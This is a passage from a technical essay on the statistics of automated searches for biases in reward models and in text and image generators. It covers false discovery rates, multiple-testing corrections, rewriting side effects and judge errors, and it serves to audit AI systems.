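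The number of biases is even harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues found 48 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 27 in a larger one and 19 in the largest, and concluded that stronger models are less affected by bias. That may be true, but they drew candidates from pairs that the target model misjudged, so a model that makes more mistakes also provides more pairs from which to propose biases. If a large share of null candidates passes, more proposals will produce more "biases" regardless of how biased the model is.

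### A search that never looks at the results

Of the other three searches, *Biases in the Blind Spot* has the strictest testing. It shares an author with the Skywork search. Its proposer reads 30 applications per task and suggests features that could influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion or fluency in Spanish. The proposer never sees the target model's decisions. A rewriter then produces two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and the researchers compare the target model's decisions on the two versions.

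Arcuschin and colleagues stress that the 30 applications are a tiny share of the data used for testing. At least one test used all 2,500 applications in the loan dataset, including these 30. The overlap does no harm because the proposer had no access to the decisions and so could not have picked features that happened to look influential. The list is effectively fixed in advance, so a Bonferroni correction on the full data is valid without a split.

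They used McNemar's test, which uses only the applications on which the decision changed. If a feature has no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. For loan applications, the target model Claude Sonnet 4 accepted applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often ($p \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$).

To save queries, the researchers tested in stages and could stop early. At each stage, their rule divides the z-score required with the full data by the square root of the share of the data used so far. With 50 features, the final threshold would be 0.05/50, which requires a z-score of about 3.3. After a quarter of the data, the required z-score would be about 6.6, so early tests use up very little of the permitted error. A second rule drops features that have almost no chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules saved about a third of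 the queries. Dropped features still counted in the Bonferroni correction.

All 23 published biases in the hiring task changed the acceptance rate by between 2.7 and 5.1 points. Smaller effects may be common, but they would rarely have passed the tests. For biases that triggered an early stop, the effects are likely to be overestimated, because results that exaggerate an effect by chance make stopping more likely.

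Only 67% of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all of them passed a much stricter paired test. The intervals probably treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. With 1,336 applications and an acceptance rate of 30%, such an interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the size of many of the effects, so the paired test is more reliable.

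The correction applies separately to each model on each task. Seven models and three tasks make 21 families, so about one false discovery would still be expected across the whole study if no feature had any effect. The count of biases also includes repeats, such as six versions of gender in the hiring results, some based on pronouns and others on first names. Arcuschin and colleagues chose not to merge them. This does not raise the FWER, but it means that the 23 results represent far fewer than 23 distinct biases.

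*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studies the human preference data from which reward models learn. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few active features from a large learned set. Across seven datasets, it finds a small number of features that people can interpret. If an autoencoder learns its features without seeing which response people preferred, the list of features is fixed before any test of preference, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' design. However, a reward model may not learn a preference found in the data, so such a preference is only a lead for an audit. Wang and colleagues had less success finding biases with a sparse autoencoder than with language model proposals.

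### Short lists fixed in advance

Most earlier work on reward model biases started from a list that researchers wrote. Wang and colleagues mention a study that altered responses along 15 attributes chosen in advance. Testing a list like this requires only a mild correction for multiple comparisons and no held-out data, and the estimates aren't inflated by picking the strongest of hundreds of candidates.

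Wang and colleagues ran a small study of this kind to check their method. They tested seven kinds of formatting on 512 prompts from a broad mixture, and bold text was the only kind that Skywork-V2-8B clearly preferred. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. With 512 pairs and a correction for seven tests, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. For a search round with 32 prompts to have the same chance, the effect must be three times as large, even without correction.

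A fixed list also makes negative results informative. The finding that emojis do not raise the reward on broad prompts is useful because readers know emojis were tested. In Arcuschin and colleagues' results, "not significant" can mean that a feature failed the test or that the proposer never suggested it for that model, so the absence of a significant result is not evidence that a model lacks the bias.

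For the same reason, fixed lists are better for comparing models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, on the same questions. Three of them share a training procedure but started from different language models, so differences between them suggest an effect of the starting model. Searching those three separately would have produced three different lists.

A fixed list misses biases that nobody would think to include, such as those involving triple spaces. A search can supply candidates for the list, which researchers can then test on other reward models with new data.

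### Why these reports cannot reveal their own false discovery rate

In Wang and colleagues' final validation step, seven of 17 candidates failed, but this 41% failure rate is not a false discovery rate. The failures probably include real biases that the stricter test missed, and the passes could include false ones. Calculating the share of false discoveries would require knowing which null hypotheses are true, which is what the search is trying to find out.

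The design of the validation step doesn't settle the question either, because the seven failures in the final test are compatible both with valid validation tests and with ones that were too lenient. If the tests were valid, at most one false candidate should have passed on average across the 20 topics (20 × 0.05). If pooling the rewriters made the tests too lenient in the way described above, and none of the 200 or so attributes that entered validation raised the reward, about seven could have passed the reward test by chance.

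A well-documented search can show that a particular attribute raises the reward on a particular kind of prompt, estimate by how much, and put an upper limit on the probability of error if the tests' assumptions hold. Readers need the number of candidates tested, the amount of new data, the correction for multiple testing, and the results for the candidates that failed to assess these claims. Measuring the actual false discovery rate requires knowing beforehand which candidates are real biases, for example because researchers built them into the reward model. Wang and colleagues planted biases this way, but only to test whether the proposer would notice them.

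## Experiments that measured how many discoveries were false

Estimating a search's false discovery rate requires a second experiment that retests every finding on fresh queries. Madras and colleagues did this for language models that look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators. They used 100 new queries per finding and calculated a new p-value for each finding.

### Counting failed retests

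The simplest estimate is the share of findings with a p-value above 0.05 in the retest. It can be slightly too low, because up to 5% of false findings pass by chance. More often it is too high, because weak but real effects fail the retest. Suppose a search produces the claim that a model exceeds 100 words in more than 20% of its summaries, and the true rate is 25%. In a retest of 100 queries, the claim passes only if at least 28 summaries exceed 100 words. That happens only 28% of the time, so this true claim will usually count as a false discovery.

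### The Storey estimator

The Storey estimator, named after the statistician John Storey, avoids most of this problem by looking only at large p-values. In a one-sided test, a p-value above 0.5 means roughly that the effect pointed the wrong way in the retest. A finding with no effect does this half the time, while a real effect rarely does. Doubling the share of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share that are false. For a list of $R$ findings and a cut-off $\lambda$, the general formula is

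$$\text{estimated false share} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of findings with } p > \lambda}{R\,(1-\lambda)}\right).$$

Madras and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.5 for their main results.

If 8 of 20 findings are false and the retest has a power of 0.6 to detect the 12 real effects, an average of 12.4 findings fail the retest. Counting every failure as false would give a false share of 62%. On average, about 4.3 findings have p-values above 0.5, so the Storey estimate averages 43%, much closer to the true 40%. However, its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for the estimate based on failures.

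The Storey estimate is too high when the truth is the opposite of the claim. For example, a language model claimed that the image generator GPT Image 2 was less than 90% accurate at completing the missing half of symmetrical Chinese characters. In the retest, the generator completed 95 of 100 correctly, which gave a p-value of 0.98. A claim like this almost always has a p-value above 0.5, so the formula counts it as two false discoveries. In one set of searches, the estimate was 1.00 although 19% of the findings in an average search passed the retest. If all of the findings had been false, only about 5% should have passed.

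The estimator can also be too low for very short lists, because the formula caps the result at 1. If a list's only finding has no effect, the estimate is 0 or 1 with about equal probability, so it averages about 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1.

The same method gives a rough check on the 17 candidates in Wang and colleagues' final test, which used fresh prompts. With two of the three rewriters, all 17 estimates of bias strength were positive, so the estimated share of candidates with no effect on the reward is 0. With the third rewriter, one estimate was negative, so the estimated share is 12%. With only 17 candidates, a few could have no effect without the method detecting them. If four had no effect, all four of their estimates would still be positive with a given rewriter about 6% of the time, assuming the estimates are independent.

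### Five methods without statistical tests

Madras and colleagues used two text tasks and three image tasks. In the text tasks, a discovery model looked for dishes for which the target model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and for topics on which the target model avoids hedging words. In the image tasks, it looked for prompts that favour certain coat colours in cats, prompts that favour right-handed people, and patterns that the image generator can or can't mirror accurately. In one finding that passed its retest, prompts about gentle cats produced more orange cats than prompts about aggressive ones.

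They compared five methods that rely on a language model's judgement or on raw rates, without a significance test:

- **Self-report** asks the target model to describe its own behaviour and sends no other queries.
- **Uniform probing** spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories and turns the observed rate in each category into a claim.
- **Repeated sampling** covers fewer categories but collects several answers to each query.
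- **Adaptive red teaming** sends small batches of unusual or adversarial queries, and writes each batch after reading the answers to the last.
- **The investigator agent** also adapts its queries, and keeps a log of every query and answer.

The table gives the average FDR by the Storey estimator, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 (0.88–0.98) | 0.67 (0.54–0.79) |
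| Uniform probing | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) | 0.67 (0.53–0.81) |
| Repeated sampling | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.59 (0.43–0.75) |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 (0.38–0.53) | 0.51 (0.34–0.67) |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 (0.19–0.36) | 0.53 (0.37–0.69) |

Counting failed retests instead changes these averages by at most 0.15, so the high rates don't depend on the choice of estimator.

On the text tasks, the two methods that adapt their queries did best. Adaptive search is dangerous when the same data is used to come up with a claim and to confirm it, but an agent that sends new queries can check a hunch and drop it if it turns out to be wrong. On the image tasks, the intervals overlap so much that no method is clearly better.

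The averages hide large differences between discovery models. For the recipe task, the researchers tried three discovery models on the same target, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the discovery model, 0.75 with GPT-4o and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But with repeated sampling, Claude had a higher FDR than GPT-4o, at 0.52 compared with 0.20. A method's published FDR is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform with another discovery model. The text averages also count the recipe task three times, once for each discovery model. If the two text tasks had equal weight, the average FDR would rise from 0.63 to 0.76 for repeated sampling and fall from 0.45 to 0.35 for adaptive red teaming.

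### What a formal test changed

The researchers then added a test to each method. They used half of the query budget for the search and half to test its findings on new queries, then used eBH to select which findings to report at a target FDR of 0.1. The next table shows the FDR and the average number of true discoveries (findings that passed the retest at 0.05) per search.

| Method | FDR with eBH, text | FDR with eBH, images | True discoveries without and with eBH, text | True discoveries without and with eBH, images |
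|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.01 (0.00–0.04) | 0.19 (0.04–0.34) | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Uniform probing | 0.02 (0.00–0.05) | 0.07 (0.00–0.20) | 1.3 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.02 (0.00–0.06) | 0.10 (0.00–0.19) | 2.2 → 1.5 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) | 0.10 (0.00–0.21) | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator agent | 0.02 (0.00–0.04) | 0.10 (0.00–0.20) | 4.0 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 2.4 |

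Madras and colleagues report that true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Part of that loss comes from halving the search budget, and the rest from eBH's strict threshold. For the investigator agent on the text tasks, the drop in false discoveries outweighed the loss of true ones. Without a test, an average search returned 7.5 findings, of which 3.5 failed the retest. With eBH, it returned 3.2 findings, of which about 0.2 failed. Uniform probing benefited much less. It returned only 0.4 findings per text search with eBH, so more than half of the searches returned nothing, and each empty search counts as having an FDR of zero.

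On some image tasks, the FDR stayed above the target of 0.1, most clearly on handedness. Four of the five methods had Storey estimates between 0.17 and 0.29 there, and for three of them even the lower end of the interval was above 0.1. Counting failed retests gives 0.12 to 0.22 for the same four methods, so the Storey estimator does not fully explain the excess. Since eBH's guarantee is a theorem, a real excess means that the experiment violated its assumptions or that the retest checked a different claim from the original test. Madras and colleagues suspect that some findings were too vague to verify, because the instructions for these five methods enforced precise wording less well than those for DISCO. When a claim is vague, two batches of queries can easily test different things.

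### DISCO against a fixed limit

DISCO runs eBH using the number of candidates it tested, while its closest alternative uses an upper limit on that number, set in advance. Both kept the FDR at about 0.01 or below. On the text tasks, DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per search (5.8–8.4), compared with 4.4 (3.1–5.7) for the alternative. On the image tasks, DISCO made 6.9 (5.8–8.0) and the alternative made 4.1 (2.7–5.5).

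The fixed limit probably explains the gap. The limit was 30 candidates on the text tasks, so with a target of 0.1, candidates with e-values of 50 passed only if there were at least six of them. After testing only 15 candidates, DISCO would need just three with that e-value. (This ignores small adjustments that both methods made to their thresholds.) DISCO's advantage disappeared on the mirror-image task, where both methods averaged about one true discovery.

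DISCO's restriction on what the selector can learn didn't seem to hurt either. At the 0.1 target, the version that showed the selector only coarse bins averaged more true discoveries in all seven combinations of task and models than the version that showed exact e-values and summaries of the target's answers. Most of the gap came from the hedging task, where the averages were 16.6 and 6.8. However, this comparison mixes two effects, because the guarantee for the version with more information also includes a penalty.

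Most of DISCO's findings had much stronger evidence than the target FDR of 0.1 required. Lowering the target to 0.025 would have lost only 8% of the true discoveries on text and 4% on images.

### Why an uncorrected method did well

The researchers also ran the uncorrected method from their synthetic test, which reports any candidate whose e-value exceeds 10. Its FDR was above the target at every level in the synthetic test, but it was 0.01 on both the text tasks (0.00–0.02) and the image tasks (0.00–0.04). The method made 7.9 true discoveries per search on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, about as many as DISCO.

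Madras and colleagues suggest that this method may be useful when nobody needs a guarantee, but say its relation to the FDR needs more work. They also observe that the gap between controlling the error for each hypothesis and controlling the FDR widens as nulls become more common. They had deliberately made real behaviours sparse in the synthetic test.

This is the same effect as in the example of 320 candidates, where the false share was much higher with 20 real biases than with 100. With $\kappa$ = 0.5 and at most three batches, a null candidate reaches an e-value of 10 about 1% of the time. If real behaviours reach it half the time, about 2% of the findings are false when half of the candidates are null, 28% when 95% are null, and 66% when 99% are null.

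The proportion of nulls was probably low in at least some of the experiments with real generators. On the handedness task, each search could test at most 20 candidates, and the uncorrected method found an average of 11.6 that passed the retest, so at most about two fifths of the tested candidates could have been null. Tuning for coverage alone may also have raised the FDR in the synthetic test, because it favours settings that let more nulls through.

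A search of a reward model may well have a higher proportion of nulls. In the running example, 20 of the 320 candidates are real biases and the other 94% are null. At the same pass rates, the uncorrected method would report about ten real biases and three false ones, so 23% of its discoveries would be false.

### From generators to reward models

The targets in these experiments produced text and images, not rewards. The eBH guarantee also applies to reward models, since its proof doesn't depend on where the e-values come from. The measured rates are much less transferable, because each search looked for one narrow kind of behaviour, named in the instructions, and tested few candidates. A reward model search is more open-ended and also depends on a rewriter to create each pair.

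Retesting should be easier with reward models, however. Their output is already a number, so retesting a reward difference needs no automatic grader, and a team can easily use several hundred pairs per finding instead of 100. Fewer weak but real biases would then fail the retest. A team can also use a different model for the retest. Madras and colleagues used the same discovery model for the search and the retest, so a consistent mistake in how it writes queries could produce a finding and then confirm it.

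### Planted biases

Wang and colleagues tested only the proposal step, using known biases that they planted in a reward model's scores. They chose three attributes that simple pattern matching can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. Their definition of a bias requires the reward model and the judge to disagree, so they used one reward model in both roles and created the disagreement themselves. They added a fixed bonus to the score of every response with the attribute in one role and subtracted it in the other. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. A trial succeeded if the proposer suggested the planted attribute after reading the responses and scores.

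For the affirmative opening, the researchers kept the bonus fixed and varied the noise. The proposer could still suggest the attribute when the bonus was very small relative to the noise. They also compared topics in which the three attributes were more or less common. The proposer succeeded more often when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it than when the attribute was rare or nearly universal. Each point comes from only ten trials, so the curves are rough. For example, five successes in ten trials give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%.

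This experiment measures how often the proposer misses a real bias. It does not measure the false discovery rate, because it stops before testing any candidates and checks only whether the planted attribute was among the suggestions. A proposer that listed every feature of every response would therefore score perfectly.

The result with heavy noise may even be a warning about false candidates. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the proposer doesn't pick only features that separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. If the proposer suggests affirmative openings mainly because they are easy to notice, it will also suggest other noticeable features that have no effect on the reward. Trials with a bonus of zero would show how much its suggestions depend on the scores.

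### A control without real biases

A direct measurement would run a whole search, from proposals to final tests, on rewards that contain no biases. Shuffling the scores that the proposer reads is not enough, because some of its suggestions could still raise the real reward when the rewriter adds them.

The tests need randomising too. For each prompt, the researcher could toss a coin and, on heads, swap the two scores in every counterfactual pair built on that prompt. Every attribute then has a true bias strength of zero, while the reward differences keep their usual size and candidates that share prompts stay correlated. Any bias the search reports is a false discovery, so the share of searches that report at least one estimates the FWER. About 150 searches would be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from the intended 5% with power 0.8.

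Tossing one coin per scenario would also preserve the correlation between related prompts, which would show whether the test wrongly treats them as independent. Swapping the scores for all three rewriters together would similarly check the pooled test in Wang and colleagues' validation step.

Running 150 searches takes a lot of compute. It takes less to reuse the saved scores from one final test and repeat only the coin tosses, which can be done thousands of times if necessary. This checks the final test but not the search before it. If the final test uses held-out data, the final test is most of what matters for false discoveries.

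To measure the FDR with a realistic mixture of real and false candidates, the researcher could add planted bonuses to the randomised rewards. Some unplanned attributes would then become real biases too. If lists earn a bonus, "explains the answer step by step" may raise the reward because the rewriter tends to add a list when making that edit. The researcher can use pattern matching to count how often each edit adds or removes a list, then calculate the true bias strength of every candidate and check the search's report against it.

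Each existing experiment contains only part of this design. The synthetic test of DISCO included known nulls but didn't use a language model. The experiments on generators did, but they lacked known nulls. Wang and colleagues planted known biases but don't report a full search with shuffled rewards or known nulls.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for superficial features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant, which shows that the procedure can return an empty list. This is weaker evidence than a control would give, because nobody had removed the signal from that subset, and *UNMASK* acknowledges that the subset may contain patterns the search couldn't express. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the other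 five subsets would show whether their lists also become empty.

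## Errors that statistical correction does not remove

A p-value, corrected or not, measures evidence of a difference between two sets of scores, but a reported bias also claims that a particular attribute caused the difference. Suppose an attribute has no effect on the reward, but the rewriter also corrects the grammar, which raises the reward by 0.2 points on average. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the typical p-value is about 0.26 on 32 pairs, 0.04 on 254 and $10^{-8}$ on 2,500, so more data make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Neither Bonferroni correction nor testing on held-out prompts removes this error, because the rewritten answers really do score higher.

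### Side effects of rewriting

In Wang and colleagues' search, the version without the attribute was usually the original answer, so the rewriter produced only the version with it. Six open models wrote the originals, and four of them had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The rewriters were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are much more capable. They were told to leave existing mistakes alone, but if they corrected some anyway, only the version with the attribute benefited.

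Comparing rewriters reveals some of these side effects. When the three rewriters lengthened the bullet points in lists of TikTok video ideas, the reward rose by 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini, 0.27 with Claude and 0.99 with Grok. The first two estimates are about 11 standard errors apart, so chance can't explain the gap. The rewriters must have made different edits, so the measured effect of longer bullet points depends on the rewriter.

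That candidate failed the final test. Another, which encourages believers in a conspiracy theory to document their observations, passed with changes of +1.73, +2.08 and −0.17 points.

### Support from two rewriters out of three

It passed because Wang and colleagues used a partial conjunction test, which asks whether an effect is present with at least two of the three rewriters. The test sorts the three p-values and doubles the middle one:

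$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2\,p_2, \quad \text{where } p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3.$$

The null hypothesis is that at most one rewriter has a real effect. Suppose exactly one does. For the middle p-value to be at or below some threshold $t$, two of the three must be, so at least one of the two rewriters without an effect must have a p-value that small. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most $2t$, which is why the middle p-value is doubled. If none of the three has an effect, the probability is at most $1.5t$. Both bounds hold however the rewriters' results are correlated.

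The test protects against an error that only one rewriter makes. It does not depend on the size of the smallest p-value. It also does not depend on the size of the largest, so a result of −0.17 did not affect the outcome.

There is a gap in how the search applied it, however. Wang and colleagues ran the test once for the reward and once for the judge, and the two supporting rewriters need not be the same. For two of the ten confirmed biases, they weren't:

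| Attribute | Measure | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages documenting observations | Bias strength | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| | Judge winrate | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Bias strength | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| | Judge winrate | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly raised the reward and lowered the judge's preference. Claude's edits raised the reward but also slightly raised the judge's preference. Grok's edits lowered the judge's preference but hardly changed the reward. A stricter test would take the larger of the two p-values for each rewriter, then double the median of those values. Eight of the ten biases would pass this test.

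Neither version protects against an error that the rewriters share. If all three correct spelling while they add an attribute, all three p-values will be small. Language models have many habits in common, so agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence than it looks.

For mechanical attributes such as triple spaces, a short script can check that the rewrite changed nothing else by collapsing the spaces and confirming that the result matches the original exactly. For other attributes, a researcher could use a placebo edit, such as rephrasing one sentence without changing its meaning. If placebo edits raise the reward by 0.3 points on average, most of a measured bias of 0.4 may come from editing itself. But a placebo measures only the side effects of editing in general, and misses those that come with a particular attribute, such as the extra length of a checklist.

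### Fidelity and similarity checks

Besides comparing the rewriters' results, Wang and colleagues ran three checks on their counterfactual pairs. The first measured fidelity, the share of rewritten answers that actually have the attribute. As judged by GPT-5 mini, fidelity was at least 91.8% for 16 of the 17 attributes, but only 77.3% for long bullet points.

The same check covered the original answers, which are supposed to lack the attribute. Long bullet points already appeared in 29.7% of them, and praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance in 33.1%. When the original already has the attribute, the pair contains no real contrast and dilutes the estimate. If editing such an answer changes nothing, the vigilance estimate of 0.24 points corresponds to about 0.36 points per answer that changed (0.24/0.67). Low fidelity in either the original or the edited answers therefore tends to hide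 biases rather than create them.

The second check looked for unnecessary changes. GPT-5 mini scored pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the two versions differ only in the target attribute. It gave a 9 or 10 to 95% of Claude's edits, 97% of Grok's and 99% of its own. These scores suggest that gross errors are rare, but they are weaker evidence about subtle ones. Each rewriter had 493 scored pairs, or about 29 per attribute if the sample was even, and only six of GPT-5 mini's pairs scored below 9. Most of its long-bullet edits must then have scored 9 or 10, even though they gained 6 points more than Claude's. The check evidently cannot show which small changes affect a reward model's score.

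In the third check, one language model guessed the attribute from random pairs, and another rated how similar each guess was to the true description. 93% of the guesses scored 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. This shows that the named attribute is usually the most visible difference between the versions, but there may be smaller ones, such as a corrected comma, that a model asked for the main difference could leave out. Asking for a complete list of differences would be a harder test.

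### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for side effects that doesn't require anyone to find them. The rewriter adds the attribute to a response $y$, then a second rewrite removes it again. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, \text{with})\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{with}), \text{without})\big),$$

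where $\text{Re}$ stands for a rewrite. If the response has the attribute to begin with, the order is reversed. Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so a habit such as correcting typos affects both and cancels out.

In one example, a film review that was full of typos and started with a vowel had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero.

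Reber and colleagues repeated this on a large set of film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The more typos they added, the more negative the single-rewrite estimate became, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to the expected value of zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works if two assumptions hold. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the attribute. The first assumption will often fail in a bias search. Suppose a rewriter lengthens an answer whenever it adds a disclaimer and shortens it whenever it removes one. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as in the disclaimer, and rewriting twice won't separate the effects. The paper presents the assumptions as sufficient conditions and doesn't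 claim that every rewriter will meet them.

Rewriting each text twice is cheap, though, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their counterfactual pairs this way. The method also helps detect side effects of rewriting, because an original and its double rewrite should both have the attribute or both lack it, so any average gap between their rewards is due to side effects. A gap near zero suggests that side effects are small but doesn't prove it, since opposite effects can cancel.

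### When the judge is wrong

A judge can also create or hide a bias. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which people prefer the version with the attribute. When they do, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$. When they prefer the version without it, the judge agrees with probability $q_0$. Leaving ties aside, the judge winrate is then

$$w = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0),$$

a formula that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies to judges of both accuracy and preference.

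If the judge errs equally often in both directions, its errors pull the winrate towards 0.5, which can hide a bias but not create one. Errors that are more common in one direction can make a bias appear where there is none. Suppose people are evenly split, and the judge agrees with 90% of those who prefer the version without the attribute but with only 70% of those who prefer the version with it. The winrate is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. On 254 pairs, that winrate has a p-value of about 0.001, even though people have no overall preference.

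If people are evenly split, the winrate is $0.5 + (q_1 - q_0)/2$. The triple-space winrate of 0.02 would need a gap of 0.96 between the judge's two agreement rates, $q_1$ and $q_0$, which is hard to believe. But gaps of only 0.18 to 0.28 would be enough to explain the winrates of 0.36 to 0.41 for another of the ten confirmed biases, opening with a claim to be objective and unbiased. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little because they thought the response with the attribute was clearly worse in the example pairs, an argument that is stronger for some attributes than for others.

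A judge can also share the reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs of answers per attribute. People preferred the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while three language model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. With such a judge, a search that only reports attributes with a judge winrate below 0.5 would never report sycophancy, however strongly the reward model favoured it. Newer judges may do better, but this needs checking.

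The most extensive evidence on false conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. Where human labels showed no significant effect, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26% of the time, compared with 8% for random labels. GPT-4o's errors were systematic enough to create false differences, whereas random errors blur real ones. Some results with very small p-values were still false positives.

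The 26% probably somewhat overestimates the rate of false discoveries, because the human labels were a finite sample and could have missed real effects. The study's tasks also compared groups of texts, not edited pairs. But its warning about flexibility in choosing the model and prompt still applies directly. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. A team should therefore choose its judge and the judge's instructions before it sees any winrates.

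With some human votes, a researcher can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ and solve the formula for $\pi$, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{w + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example above, this gives (0.40 + 0.9 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5, the correct answer. The denominator is close to zero for a poor judge, which magnifies any error in the estimates. In one set of experiments, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that in some settings none of the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true value. The corrected intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to give much information about it.

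The agreement rates must also be measured on the same kind of text that the judge is grading. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. A judge's accuracy presumably varies between attributes too, so agreement with people on a general benchmark is weak evidence that it can judge flattery accurately.

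When the final list of proposed biases is short, it is simpler to have people judge the response pairs. If the true winrate under human judgments is 0.40, about 150 pairs are enough for a test at the 0.05 level to have a power of 0.8. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. People also have biases, and a few raters may not represent a model's users.

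### Prompts that resemble each other

How far a test overstates the evidence by treating related prompts as independent depends on how many prompts each scenario supplies and how closely their results agree. Take $n$ pairs with $m$ from each scenario, a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two reward differences from the same scenario. Each pair then has $m-1$ relatives, and each relative adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

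$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With eight prompts per scenario and $\rho$ = 0.1, it is 1.7, so the true standard error is 1.3 times the reported one. A reported p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a z-score of 2.58. Dividing by 1.3 gives 1.98, so the real p-value is about 0.024. The table gives the real p-value for a reported 0.005 in other cases, using a normal approximation.

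| Prompts per scenario | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.12 |

Even a weak correlation within scenarios greatly reduces the information in a sample when each scenario supplies many prompts. If the correlation is 0.1, thirty scenarios can never provide more information than 300 independent pairs, however many prompts a language model writes for each scenario.

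Wang and colleagues also generated several prompts from each scenario. If their test prompts had a design effect of 1.7, four of the ten confirmed biases would miss the threshold of 0.01. The actual design effect could be smaller or larger, and it could differ between attributes.

A researcher can test the averages for each scenario or resample whole scenarios when calculating the standard error. Both methods need a few dozen scenarios to be reliable, and neither accounts for resemblance between scenarios. If one language model wrote all the prompts from a single topic description, the prompts may share a tone that real users don't have. A researcher could detect this only by testing prompts from another source.

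### One topic or all topics

A finding can hold for one topic and fail for another. The effect of triple spaces, for example, ranges from 2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails. It is also positive for questions about the model's consciousness (2.31) and medical advice (1.09), and negative for Python debugging (−2.20) and high-school maths (−1.42). Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias mostly appears in conversational requests for plain text. That fits many of the topics, but not short explanations of scientific concepts, which are also plain text and have an effect of −2.34.

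Pooling the topics can produce a misleading p-value as well as a misleading average. The twenty topics have 240 prompts each and an average effect of 0.07 points. A test that treats all 4,800 prompts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05, which might be mistaken for weak evidence of a general bias. But the topic averages have a standard deviation of 1.6, so treating each topic as one observation gives a standard error of 0.36 and a p-value of about 0.4. The design effect, calculated here with topics in place of scenarios, is roughly 70.

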